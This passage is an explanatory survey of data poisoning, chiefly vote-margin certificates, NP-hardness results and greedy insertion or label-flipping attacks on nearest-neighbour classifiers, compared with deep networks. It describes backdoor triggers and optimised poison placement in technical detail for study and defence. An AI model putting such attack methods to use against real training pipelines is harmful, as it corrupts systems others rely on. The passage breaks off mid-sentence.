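# Training-data poisoning of deep neural networks, and whether results about nearest-neighbour classifiers carry over to them

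## What is data poisoning, and what would it mean for a nearest-neighbour result to carry over?

Data poisoning means adding, altering or removing training examples to change what the trained model does. This is often the easy way to attack a model, because so much training data, such as product reviews, web pages and users' email, comes from strangers. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) observes that an attacker can inject malicious examples into a system that trains on its users' data simply by opening an account. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, adds that an attacker without much money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

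Research on data poisoning has produced theorems about nearest-neighbour classifiers, a simple method that dates from the 1950s, but mostly experiments on deep neural networks, which are what most people worry about. Whether the theorems also hold for deep networks depends a good deal on the theorem and on how the two kinds of classifier use their data.

### Looking examples up, and training on them

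A classifier gives an input a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "7" for a picture of a handwritten digit. It bases its labels on a training set, a collection of inputs that already have labels. A test input is a new input for the classifier to label, and test accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly.

Training a k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) involves little more than storing the examples. To classify a test input, it measures the distance from that input to every stored example, finds the k closest, and returns the most common label among them. Suppose k is 5, and the five stored digits closest to a new picture are labelled 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1. The classifier returns 7 by three votes to two, but an attacker who relabels one of those 7s as a 1 changes the answer to 1. A radius-nearest-neighbour classifier (rNN) takes the same vote among all training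 examples within a fixed distance r of the input, so the number of votes depends on how many examples are that close. Both classifiers can use any measure of distance. The experiments in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) use the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two inputs.

A deep network, by contrast, is a chain of layers, each of which uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn one list of numbers into another. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The training program computes a loss (a score for how wrong the outputs are on some training examples), works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Afterwards, the weights are all the network keeps of its training set. Every example has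 influenced the same weights, so there is no list of five neighbours to inspect when a prediction is wrong.

Neural networks and k-NN can be combined. The numbers that a network computes for an input in an inner layer can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space called the feature space. An encoder is a network, usually trained beforehand, that turns inputs into such points. One can then run k-NN on these points instead of on raw pixels, and Jia and colleagues note that with good features it can be about as accurate as a neural network. This is one reason to hope that the theorems proved for k-NN apply beyond it.

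For an attacker, though, the difference between the methods is large. Against k-NN, the attacker can work out the effect of a changed example by recounting the votes. Against a network, the attacker has to choose poison that will make the model do what the attacker wants after the victim has trained it by minimising the loss on the poisoned data. Researchers call this problem bilevel because the victim's optimisation is nested inside the attacker's. To check even one candidate poison exactly, the attacker has to retrain the network.

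### What an attacker can do

The poisoning size is the number of training examples that the attacker adds, alters or removes. Jia and colleagues define it as the smallest number of such changes that turns the clean training set D into the poisoned one D′, which comes to

max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|.

If an attacker replaces ten of the 1,000 examples in D and adds five more, D′ has 1,005 examples, 990 of which are also in D, and the poisoning size is 15.

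These powers are not equally realistic. Steinhardt and colleagues let their attacker add examples but not alter existing ones, reasoning that systems take in new data all the time, whereas changing old data requires breaking into the system first. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, as a dishonest worker paid to label photographs could. Other attackers control the inputs but not the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared database but antivirus software labels it.

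Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design, while a black-box attacker knows next to nothing. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the design but not the weights. Theorists usually assume full knowledge. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this assumption with an old security principle that a system is not very safe if its safety depends on keeping its workings secret. Partial knowledge can also be enough for an effective attack. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues simulated an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in a future message. Adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages.

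### What an attacker can want

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy across ordinary inputs. Nelson and colleagues did this by sending emails that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The user correctly marks these emails as spam, and the filter trains on them and learns to count everyday words as evidence of spam. It then starts keeping legitimate mail out of the inbox, until the user gives up and switches it off.

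A targeted attack aims to change the output on one or a few chosen inputs. In the same study, a contractor who wants to win a bid sends the victim spam full of a competitor's company name, products and employees. The filter then blocks the competitor's offer but still works for everyone else. NIST observes that indiscriminate attacks usually do enough damage to show up in routine accuracy figures. A single missing email does not noticeably change those figures, and NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

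A backdoor is a behaviour that the attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, the attacker might add a small patch to some training images and change their labels to "speed limit". The trained classifier then behaves normally on images without the patch, but labels a stop sign as "speed limit" when someone sticks the patch on it. This attacker needs access to the training set and, later, to the test input.

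Whether an attack is clean-label is a separate matter from its aim. In a clean-label attack every altered example still carries a label that looks correct to a person. Imagine photographs of dogs, slightly retouched, all of which still look like dogs and carry the label "dog", but which cause the trained model to call one particular cat a dog. Someone checking the labels by hand would find nothing to correct. Researchers mostly study targeted attacks in this form, and NIST gives the reason: an attacker who controls the labels can just insert a few copies of the target with the wrong label, which is effective and not very interesting. (Usage varies, and some authors treat clean-label attacks as a kind of backdoor.)

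Poisoning is different from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters a test input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Evasion attacks on neural networks have their own large literature, and people discussing poisoning sometimes mix in results from it.

### Where the subject came from

The theory of data poisoning predates the attacks. In the 1980s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model in which each training example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary, who has unlimited computing power and knows the internal state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, proved a limit for this model. If an algorithm must reach an error of at most ε whatever the distribution of the data, then under very weak conditions it can tolerate only a rate of malicious examples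 below ε/(1 + ε). For 90 percent accuracy, the limit is about 9 percent. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare Valiant's adversary, who corrupts a random subset of the examples, with a "nasty" one who also picks the subset. The nasty adversary is closer to a real poisoner, who is unlikely to choose examples at random.

Practical attacks began in computer security. NIST dates the first to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In the 2008 spam study, 101 attack emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, made the filter useless. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because each attack email was extremely long. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

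Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, then used optimisation to design the poisoned example. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. They took an image of a single digit, gave it the wrong label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's loss on held-out data. In the runs they show, adding this one image to a training sample of 100 raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The sample was tiny and the results varied a lot from run to run, but the optimised image did far more harm than a random mislabelling.

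Attacks on deep networks came next. In 2017 Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which NIST lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack, and many targeted and clean-label attacks on image classifiers followed. Defences have not solved the problem, and in 2025 NIST still described many advances against attacks on machine learning as empirical, adopted because they seem to work in practice.

### Four things that might carry over

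A nearest-neighbour result could "carry over" to deep networks in at least four senses. A classifier can satisfy one without satisfying the others, so each is tested separately below.

A certificate is a proof that no poisoning up to a stated size can change a given prediction. Experiments cannot provide this proof. The space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, as Steinhardt and colleagues point out, and a defence that survives the known attacks may still fail against a new one. For k-NN and rNN, Jia and colleagues derive a certificate for each prediction from the margin of the vote. Certified accuracy is a proved lower bound on accuracy over a whole test set under every poisoning up to a stated size. If 70 out of 100 test inputs have correct predictions that provably survive any ten poisoned examples, the certified accuracy at poisoning size ten is 70%.

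It would be a mistake to think that networks have no theorems of this sort. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, or rather its opening pages, is a good guide to how recent they are: 

that 2024 paper still found no exact poisoning certificates for neural networks, and then supplied one for wide networks under label flipping. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) includes a method for finding the smallest number of flipped labels that overturns a prediction. Both concern flipped labels only. The k-NN certificate covers arbitrary poison and costs no more than counting votes, and that is the version a network would have to match.

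The next candidate is a guarantee that an attack is close to the best possible. When an attack on a network fails, the experiment alone doesn't show whether the network is robust or the attack was weak. For k-NN, some attacks provably come within a stated distance of the worst possible damage. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, give one that inserts examples, and Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, give one that flips labels. The second group wants such guarantees partly to compare classifiers fairly, since ranking them by robustness to poisoning requires knowing that the attacks used in the test are nearly as damaging as possible.

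A third kind of result concerns how much computation the attacker needs. Vartanian and colleagues prove that finding the best attack on k-NN is NP-hard, even when k is 1 and the attacker may insert only one example. A fast method that always found the best attack would also provide fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody knows one. This gives defenders limited reassurance, because an attacker rarely needs the best attack, and a good one may take little computation to find. Even if finding the best attack on a neural network is a similar problem, someone would have to prove separately that it is hard.

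The last property is locality, meaning that an example in k-NN affects only inputs close to it. For inserted examples, Vartanian and colleagues define an "influencing region", a ball around each test input where the new examples must lie to change the prediction. Suppose k = 3 and a test input's three nearest neighbours are all labelled "minus". An attacker who wants "plus" needs two of the three votes. Two new plus examples are enough if they lie closer to the input than its second-nearest neighbour does. If they lie further out, adding more of them doesn't help, because two minus examples are still closer. For rNN, the ball has radius r.

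A local effect can still do harm, because the balls around different inputs can overlap, and one example placed in the overlap counts against all of them. In synthetic tests with ten target inputs, the best single insertion captured about 2.7 of them on average when the data had two dimensions, and all ten when it had 32. Closeness also depends on the space in which it is measured, so two images that are far apart as pixels may be neighbours in feature space. Still, the ball limits which inputs an added example can affect, and the support vector machine of Biggio and colleagues has no such limit. One added digit moved a boundary that all inputs share and changed the predictions on at least a tenth of the test digits.

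Neither of the two papers with provable attacks on k-NN proves anything about deep networks. Vartanian and colleagues mention neural networks only in their survey of earlier work, and the three open problems they list all concern k-NN: a faster approximation for the single-point attack, a bound that does not depend on k, and defences that increase the amount of computation an attacker needs.

The label-flipping paper contains a remark that could be misread as a comparison. In both the 2023 preprint and the journal version, Ihara Centurion and colleagues write that an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, is less effective on deep networks because such networks can approximate arbitrary functions. They call it a poisoning method, but by their own description it adds noise to test inputs, which makes it evasion. None of their theorems supports the remark, and their proofs in the journal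 version concern k-NN with two labels. They announce open problems at the start but list none at the end, where they suggest only that their way of dividing the data into small clusters might also yield defences.

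## How many poisoned examples can a nearest-neighbour classifier withstand?

The number of poisoned examples a nearest-neighbour prediction can withstand is about half the winning label's lead in votes. If "7" leads by 100 votes, an attacker who poisons fewer than 50 examples can't change the prediction, however they choose those examples. Jia and colleagues give a short proof of this for both k-NN and rNN.

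### Counting the votes

Call the winning label a and the runner-up b, and let s_a and s_b be their votes among the neighbours of a test input. Votes can tie, so the classifier needs a fixed ranking of the labels to settle ties. Let t be 1 if a would win a tie against b, and 0 if b would win it. Then the prediction stays a under every poisoning of size up to

⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

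In k-NN, one poisoned example can take at most one vote from a and give at most one to b, because it replaces at most one neighbour. If the attacker adds an example close to the test input, it enters the neighbourhood and pushes out the furthest neighbour. If the attacker deletes a neighbour, the next closest example moves in. Altering an example amounts to a deletion plus an addition, but together they still replace at most one neighbour. The same limit on votes holds for rNN, where an altered example can leave the ball as a vote for a and come back as a vote for b.

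After e poisoned examples, the lead is at least s_a − s_b − 2e. Label a still wins if this bound is positive, or if it is zero and a wins ties. The formula gives the largest e that guarantees this. The remaining labels started with no more votes than b, so making one of them win is no easier.

Suppose k is 11, with nine votes for "7" and two for "1". The lead is seven, so the formula gives a tolerance of three poisoned examples under either tie rule. Three can at worst change the vote to 6–5, and a fourth can change it to 5–6. The tie rule matters when the lead is even. With k = 10 and a vote of 6–4, one relabelled neighbour produces a 5–5 tie, so the prediction can withstand one poisoned example if ties go to "7" and none otherwise.

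This bound is exact for an attacker who can change labels. Relabelling four of the nine 7s is enough to overturn the 9–2 vote, so nobody can prove a better certificate without restricting the attacker.

By the same formula, 1-NN tolerates zero poisoned examples, because its only neighbour wins by one vote to nil. An attacker can change the prediction by inserting a copy of the test input with the wrong label. More generally, even a unanimous vote tolerates only about k/2 poisoned examples, so protection against 1,000 of them requires a k of at least about 2,000.

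Several training examples can also be exactly the same distance from the input. If the classifier broke such ties at random, the neighbours could change even without poison. Jia and colleagues avoid this by ranking tied examples in a fixed order, for instance by a cryptographic hash of their contents, so that poison can't change the order of the clean ones.

A defender can apply the formula without seeing the clean votes, using a training set that may already contain poison, because the poisoning size is the same whether one counts from the clean set to the poisoned one or back again. If the formula gives 20, an attacker would have needed at least 21 poisoned examples to change the answer. The same count works for backdoors, because the defender counts the votes around whatever input arrives, including any trigger.

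### One attacker, many test inputs

The certificate treats each test input separately, as if the attacker could use the whole poisoning size against every one. For rNN, Jia and colleagues prove a better guarantee, which they call joint certification.

The result depends on how the two classifiers choose which examples vote. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier counts a fixed number of examples, so a new one can push an old one out. A radius-based classifier counts every example within a fixed distance, so an attacker can take a vote away from the winning label only by deleting or altering an example that has that label.

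Suppose the attacker can poison three examples. The classifier labels one test image "7" and another "2", each with a lead of five votes, and the runner-up would win a tie. Each prediction is certified against at most two poisoned examples, so if we consider them separately, neither is certified against three, and the certified accuracy on the pair is zero. But the attacker has to break both predictions with the same three examples. Even if all three new votes land in both balls and count for both runners-up, each lead only falls to two. The attacker must also remove two 7s from one ball and two 2s from the other. An example has only one label, so no single removal does both, and the attacker needs four removals but has only three. At least one prediction survives, and the certified accuracy on the pair rises to 50%.

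The general theorem applies this argument to any group of test inputs with different predicted labels, so a group on a ten-label problem has at most ten inputs. The argument does not help when an input's lead is smaller than the poisoning size, because added votes alone can overturn the prediction, or when the lead is more than twice the poisoning size, because the prediction is already safe. Jia and colleagues therefore form groups only from the inputs in between.

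The argument fails for k-NN, because an added example pushes out an old one, whatever its label. One new example can push a 7 out of the first image's neighbourhood and a 2 out of the second's, without the attacker deleting anything. Joint certification for k-NN may still be possible, but it would have to track which examples are at the edge of which neighbourhoods, and Jia and colleagues don't attempt it.

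Even for rNN, the bound is probably pessimistic, because the proof doesn't use the locations of the test inputs. If two balls don't overlap, no added example can be in both, but the proof counts it as if it could.

### How much this guarantees on real images

Jia and colleagues (2022) computed certified accuracy on two standard image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. They compared images by the distance between their histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which are hand-designed features that record the strength of edges in each direction in each part of an image. A trained encoder would have given better features, but an attacker might have poisoned the encoder too, and the theorem covers only poisoning of the labelled examples that vote.

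They set k to 5,000. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of each class, so a unanimous vote for "frog" would require every frog in the training set to be closer to the test image than any other training image. The large k makes a larger lead in votes possible. With a smaller k, the classifier made fewer mistakes on clean data, but its certified accuracy fell faster as the poisoning size grew. The radius in rNN involves the same trade-off.

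At a poisoning size of 1,000, about 1.7% of MNIST, a prediction needs a lead of roughly 2,000 votes to be certified on its own. Here joint certification raised the certified accuracy of rNN by 15.1 percentage points, and at large poisoning sizes rNN overtook k-NN for this reason. (Both also beat two certified ensembles of trained classifiers with similar clean accuracy, and features from a trained encoder improved them further.)

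Jia and colleagues ran the same comparison for backdoor attacks, using a white square in the bottom right corner of the test images as the trigger. The certified accuracies were similar, because adding the square to a test image rarely changes how a clean classifier labels it.

### What happens as the dataset grows

With a fixed k, an attacker needs about k/2 well-placed examples to change a k-NN classifier's prediction for a test input, however large the training set is. If k is 5, three examples placed on top of the test input, all with the same wrong label, take three of the five votes. As the training set grows, the share of it that the attacker must poison shrinks towards zero.

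But letting k grow with the training set helps make k-NN consistent, meaning that its error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach as the data grow. The classical condition for consistency, which goes back to the statistician Charles Stone in 1977, is that k should grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, where n is the number of training examples. A larger k averages out the noise in individual labels, and a shrinking k/n keeps the neighbours close to the input.

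If a share p of the examples near a test input carry the most common label and a smaller share q carry the runner-up, then with a large k the lead will be about (p − q)k votes, and the prediction withstands about (p − q)k/2 poisoned examples. This number grows without limit as k grows. But as a fraction of the dataset it still shrinks, because about k/2 poisoned examples are always enough to change the prediction, and k/n goes to zero. The table gives these values for the best case, a unanimous vote.

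| Choice of k | Tolerated with 10,000 training examples | Tolerated with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 11 | 5 (0.05%) | 5 (0.0005%) |
| About √n (101, then 1,001) | 50 (0.5%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| About n/10 (1,001, then 100,001) | 500 (5%) | 50,000 (5%) |

If an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the dataset. Only the last row's tolerance grows as fast, but that row violates the condition for consistency. One tenth of the dataset always votes, however far away some of it is, so adding data doesn't shrink the neighbourhood. Fixing the radius in rNN has the same effect. The number of voters and the number of tolerated poisoned examples both grow in proportion to the data, but the neighbourhood stays the same size.

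Whether an attacker needs more poison against k-NN as the training set grows depends on whether one counts poisoned examples or their percentage of the training set, on how k changes, and on the input. Where p and q are nearly equal, the lead is small for any realistic k, and a few poisoned examples are enough to change the prediction.

Robustness to evasion, in which an attacker alters test inputs, also depends on k. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) proved that k-NN can be inherently fragile when k is small, but that its robustness approaches that of the best possible classifier when k grows fast enough.

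### When the attacker can influence k

All of this assumes that k is fixed beforehand, but people often choose it by cross-validation. They split the training set into, say, ten groups, predict the labels of each group from the other nine with every candidate k, and keep the k that gives the fewest mistakes. Any poison in the training set therefore affects the choice of k.

*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives a case in which a poisoned example affects a prediction without being near the test input. The example is not among the input's three nearest neighbours, so it has no vote, but it changes the best k from 3 to 5, and the votes of the two added neighbours change the prediction from "star" to "triangle". Li and colleagues call the method of Jia and colleagues unsound for ignoring this effect. That seems a little harsh, because Jia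 and colleagues used a fixed k, and their theorem is correct in that setting. A defender who sets k in advance, or chooses it on trusted data, can still use the theorem.

The problem is much harder for everyone else. Li and colleagues start from a given training set, suppose that up to e of its examples are poisoned, and ask whether deleting them could change the prediction. With 1,617 examples and e = 16, there are around 10^38 possible deletions, each requiring a new round of cross-validation.

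The program gets round this with a quick check. For each candidate k, it takes the k + e nearest neighbours, deletes e that carry the winning label, and tests whether that label still wins. If it does, and every candidate k gives the same label, the prediction is proved safe without running cross-validation. If the check fails, the program works out how many close neighbours any successful deletion must include, which rules out most of the possibilities, and then searches the rest. It ends by proving that the prediction is safe, finding a set of examples whose deletion overturns it, or running out of time.

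The quick check can certify even 1-NN because Li and colleagues consider only added poison. Suppose the three nearest examples are all stars and at most two of them are poison. Then at least one star is genuine, so the nearest neighbour will still be a star once the poison is removed. The apparent contradiction arises because Jia and colleagues also allow for altered and deleted examples. An attacker could have deleted a genuine triangle next to the test input, and looking at the three stars would not reveal the deletion.

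Li and colleagues tested their method in 2023 on six datasets, with these results:

| Dataset | Training examples | Poisoning size | Proved safe | Proved possible to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 135 | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% |
| HAR (smartphone motion data) | 9,784 | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Letter (printed letters) | 18,999 | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
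| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% |

The Letter result is less alarming than it looks, because the dataset has 26 labels and only about 730 examples of each letter, so a poisoning size of 190 is about a quarter of the examples of one letter. The CIFAR-10 result is more worrying, as 150 examples are only 0.3% of the training set but can decide almost two thirds of the predictions. These results show that a small part of the data could be responsible for the predictions, not that the predictions are wrong or that anyone poisoned the data.

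An earlier method by the same researchers, from *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2022), could prove that a prediction was safe but not that it was vulnerable. It works out which values of k could come out best after some deletion, then checks that they all lead to the same label. In the 2023 comparison, it left 64.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 25.0% of the MNIST ones undecided. The newer method showed almost all of these images to be vulnerable or left them unresolved, so it certified hardly any extra predictions on the large datasets. It did show that most of the remaining predictions are vulnerable, but it took 558 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with one second for the older method.

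The computation needed for certification can also depend on which alternative datasets it has to cover. In *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Fan and Koutris (2022) studied databases whose records contradict one another, for example because two of them put the same postcode in different cities. Such a database can be cleaned up in many ways, and certification means checking that k-NN gives the same answer under all of them. They proved that, depending on the consistency rules, either a fast method exists or the problem is coNP-hard, in which case nobody expects a fast method to exist. The problem is easier for Jia and colleagues because their attacker can make any changes at all, so the worst case is obvious.

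### Certificates since then

Voting ignores how far away each neighbour is, so one at distance 0.1 counts as much as one at distance 10. Losing this information is a serious problem when there are only a few labelled examples. With five pictures of each animal, k has to be small, so the winning class can lead by only a few votes.

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) presents a classifier designed for this case. It runs every picture through an encoder and measures the distance from the test picture to each labelled example. For each label, it drops an equal number of the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. It then predicts the label with the smallest average. Suppose the five dogs are all at distances near 2 and the five cats near 7, and the attacker replaces one cat with a copy of the test picture, at distance 0. A 1-NN classifier would now predict "cat". FCert drops the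 0, so the cats still average about 7 and the prediction remains "dog".

The resulting certificate depends on both how far apart the labels are and how many examples the attacker controls. Wang and colleagues prove that it is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger poisoning size for this classifier without extra assumptions. In their experiments on three image datasets, FCert tolerated more poisoned examples than the k-NN vote and was about as accurate on clean data as the usual methods. However, the guarantee requires an untampered encoder and a majority of unpoisoned examples for each label. Wang and colleagues also concede that an attacker may be unable to poison the examples when a user takes a handful from a trusted source.

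No certificate from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced the theorem of Jia and colleagues for poisoned training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives essentially the same bound, half the winning class's lead in votes with a correction for ties, for majority votes among networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Work on nearest neighbours has mostly turned to other threats. *When Imputation Changes the Nearest Neighbor* (2026) certifies which stored sensor recording is closest to a new one when some measurements are missing. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) gives an exact method for certifying robustness to evasion.

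Evasion certificates are not evidence of robustness to poisoning. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves that a small change to the input can't change a 1-NN prediction if the nearest example with a different label is sufficiently further away than the nearest one with the predicted label. This holds because a small change to the input changes every distance only a little. But a poisoner can insert a wrongly labelled example at distance zero from the input, and then it doesn't matter how far away the other examples were.

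## How hard is it to find the best attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier?

If an attacker cares about only one test input, the best attack on k-NN is easy to find. They count the votes and put enough examples with the label they want right next to the input. The problem is harder when the attacker has many targets and can add only a few examples, because each example should then influence the vote on as many targets as possible. Vartanian and colleagues proved this problem NP-hard, even when the attacker can add only one example.

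### Where to put one example

The attacker in the insertion problem knows the training set, k and the distance measure. They are given a pool of targets and a label, and can insert at most b new examples, all with that label. Their goal is to make the classifier assign the label to as many of the targets as possible.

With 1-NN, the ball around each target, inside which a new example can change its label, reaches as far as the target's nearest neighbour. The best single insertion is wherever the most balls overlap. (For larger k the attacker may need up to k′ = ⌈k/2⌉ copies of the example to win the vote.)

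In two dimensions, one could draw the disks and look for the darkest patch. To show that no fast method works in general, Vartanian and colleagues start from the maximum independent set problem, which is known to be NP-hard. An example of this problem is finding the longest possible guest list for a party when some pairs of people have quarrelled and no such pair can be invited together.

The proof turns the guest list into an attack by giving each person their own dimension:

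- For each person, there is a target whose ball contains only points where that person's coordinate is zero or more.
- For each quarrelling pair, there is a target whose ball contains only points where the pair's two coordinates add up to less than zero.

The sum of two non-negative numbers can't be negative, so no point lies in a pair's ball and in the balls of both its members. The construction also repeats each pair's target as many times as there are people. An insertion that misses one pair's ball therefore loses at least as many targets as it could gain from all the people's balls together, so a best insertion lies in every pair's ball. The people whose balls also contain it form the longest possible guest list.

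Suppose Ann has quarrelled with Bob, and Bob with Carol. There is one target for each person and three copies of the target for each quarrelling pair, which makes nine. A point a short way from the origin in the direction (1, −2, 1) lies in both pairs' balls, because 1 − 2 is negative, and in Ann's and Carol's balls, so it captures eight of the nine targets. No point captures all nine. The best insertion therefore corresponds to inviting Ann and Carol, and a fast method for finding best insertions would also find the best guest list for any party. Finally, the proof places one training example on the edge of each ball, which makes it the target's nearest neighbour and gives the ball the right size. Vartanian and colleagues extend the proof to larger budgets and to every odd k.

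This construction needs as many dimensions as there are people. If the number of dimensions d is fixed, the problem is no longer hard in the same sense. Vartanian and colleagues cite a 1995 algorithm by Crama, Hansen and Jaumard whose running time grows like n^(d+1), where n is the number of balls. *On a unit ball placement problem* (Petručeņa, 2026) reduces this to n^d for balls of equal size. For 50 targets in the plane, n^d is only 2,500. In 32 dimensions it is about 10^54, and it would be quicker to check, for each of the 2^50 (about 10^15) subsets of the targets, whether the subset's balls have a point in common.

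Vartanian and colleagues use a more careful version of that search. It finds the pairs of balls that overlap, then the triples, and so on, skipping any set that contains a smaller set with no common point. The attacker can stop it at any time and use the best insertion found so far. The search finishes quickly when few balls overlap, but the number of sets to check is exponential when nearly all of them do.

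### Spending a larger budget

With several examples to insert, the attacker can be greedy and make the best single insertion, then the best one given the first, and so on. Vartanian and colleagues prove that this captures at least

(1/k′)(1 − 1/e)

of what the best attack with the same budget would capture. For k = 1 that is 63%, and for k = 5, where k′ is 3, it is 21%.

To see where the 63% comes from, suppose k is 1 and the best ten insertions capture 40 targets between them. At least one of the ten must capture four or more, and the greedy attacker's first insertion does at least as well as that one. By the same reasoning, each later insertion closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap between the greedy attacker's total and 40. After ten insertions the gap is at most 0.9^10, or about 35%, of 40, so the greedy attacker has captured at least 65% as many targets as the best attack. For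 larger budgets this guaranteed share falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The factor 1/k′ comes from stacking copies. When k is 5, the greedy attacker may put three copies in each place, and so reach only a third as many places as the best attack might. (As written, the proof also requires a budget divisible by k′.) The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. At k = 5,000, the value in the certificate experiments of Jia and colleagues, it is 0.025% of the optimum.

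A bigger problem is that the guarantee requires each insertion to be the best one available, and finding it is the NP-hard problem described earlier. If each insertion achieves only half of the best possible gain, the guarantee for k = 1 drops from 63% to 39%. The attacker can at least tell whether each search finished, and so whether the full guarantee applies.

Choosing a limited number of sets to cover as many items as possible is called maximum coverage. For sets in general, no fast method can guarantee more than the greedy method's 63% of the optimum unless P = NP. Fast methods can do better for some geometric shapes. According to *Approximation Algorithms for Geometric Maximum Coverage* (Bhore, Chan and Manurangsi, 2026), they can get as close to the optimum as one likes for disks in the plane, but for equal-sized balls in three dimensions 63% is still the best known guarantee, and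 no fast method can get arbitrarily close unless P = NP. These results are only a rough guide to poisoning, since they concern choosing from a given list of objects, whereas the attacker can insert an example anywhere.

### Ten insertions against fifty targets

In 2022, Vartanian and colleagues tried the greedy attack on two 1-NN classifiers. One stored 10,000 MNIST digits, and the other stored 6,000 recordings from HAPT, a dataset of sensor readings from people doing everyday activities. Each attacker had 50 targets, all of which the classifier originally put in the same class. Inserting ten examples was enough to change the labels of more than half the targets on both datasets. For MNIST, that is one inserted example for every thousand stored.

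The search had about a minute per insertion, so it may often have stopped before finding the best attack, which could be stronger. On the other hand, the attacker could choose any list of 784 numbers as an "image", with no requirement that it look like a digit, so someone who glanced through the training set might well notice it. Vartanian and colleagues say that an attacker can add such constraints to the search, but these experiments don't measure how much they would weaken the attack.

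The attack gets stronger as the number of dimensions grows. In the synthetic tests with ten targets, more training data could weaken it. With normally distributed data in 16 dimensions, the best insertion captured 9.7 targets when there were eight training examples but only 6.1 when there were 128, because more data means closer neighbours and so smaller balls. In 32 dimensions, one insertion captured all ten targets even with the extra data.

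The geometry of high-dimensional data probably explains this. As *GICDM* (2026) points out, the squared distance between two random points from a normal distribution in many dimensions is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. In 32 dimensions, a typical point is about 5.7 from the centre, and two typical points are about 8 apart. An example near the centre is therefore closer to most targets than a typical training example is, so it can become the nearest neighbour of many targets at once.

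That suggests defending the classifier by reducing the number of dimensions before looking for neighbours. Vartanian and colleagues did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Reducing MNIST from 784 dimensions to 32 weakened the attack by 26% for one insertion and by 12% for twenty, and raised the classifier's error rate slightly, from 10.2% to 10.3%. On HAPT, PCA weakened the attack by only 8–11% and raised the error rate from 8.7% to 11.1%.

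Reducing the number of dimensions much further is usually a bad idea, as the error rate on MNIST doubles at eight dimensions and reaches 61% at two. But on Madelon, an artificial dataset, reducing to eight dimensions cut the error rate from 34.7% to 18.0%, so a defender would want to do it there even without the threat of an attack. Overall, this looks like an easy way to weaken the attack somewhat, though a 12% reduction still leaves an attacker with twenty insertions in a strong position.

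### Flipping labels

Ihara Centurion and colleagues study an attacker who can flip up to m labels in a dataset of n points with binary labels, but can't insert points. The attacker wants k-NN to mislabel as many of the n points as possible. Neighbourhoods overlap here too, so one flip can change the vote for many points.

The algorithm first splits the data at random into clusters. If a point and its k nearest neighbours all fall in the same cluster, only flips inside that cluster can change the point's label, so the attacker can treat each cluster as a separate problem. Within a cluster, the algorithm tries every possible set of flips and records the most damage possible with one flip, two flips, and so on.

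The algorithm then divides the m flips among the clusters. Suppose that in cluster A one flip causes four errors and two cause five, while in cluster B one flip causes one error and two cause seven. An attacker with two flips who always takes the best next one would start in A and cause five errors in total, although using both flips in B would cause seven. The algorithm finds the better division by dynamic programming. It adds the clusters one at a time and keeps a table of the best total so far for each number of flips.

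All of this is exact except for points that the random cuts have separated from one of their neighbours. The partition adapts to the spacing of the data, with wider clusters where points are sparse, and this keeps such separations rare. If γ is the distance from a point to its kth nearest neighbour, the chance that the partition separates the point from another one at distance δ is at most

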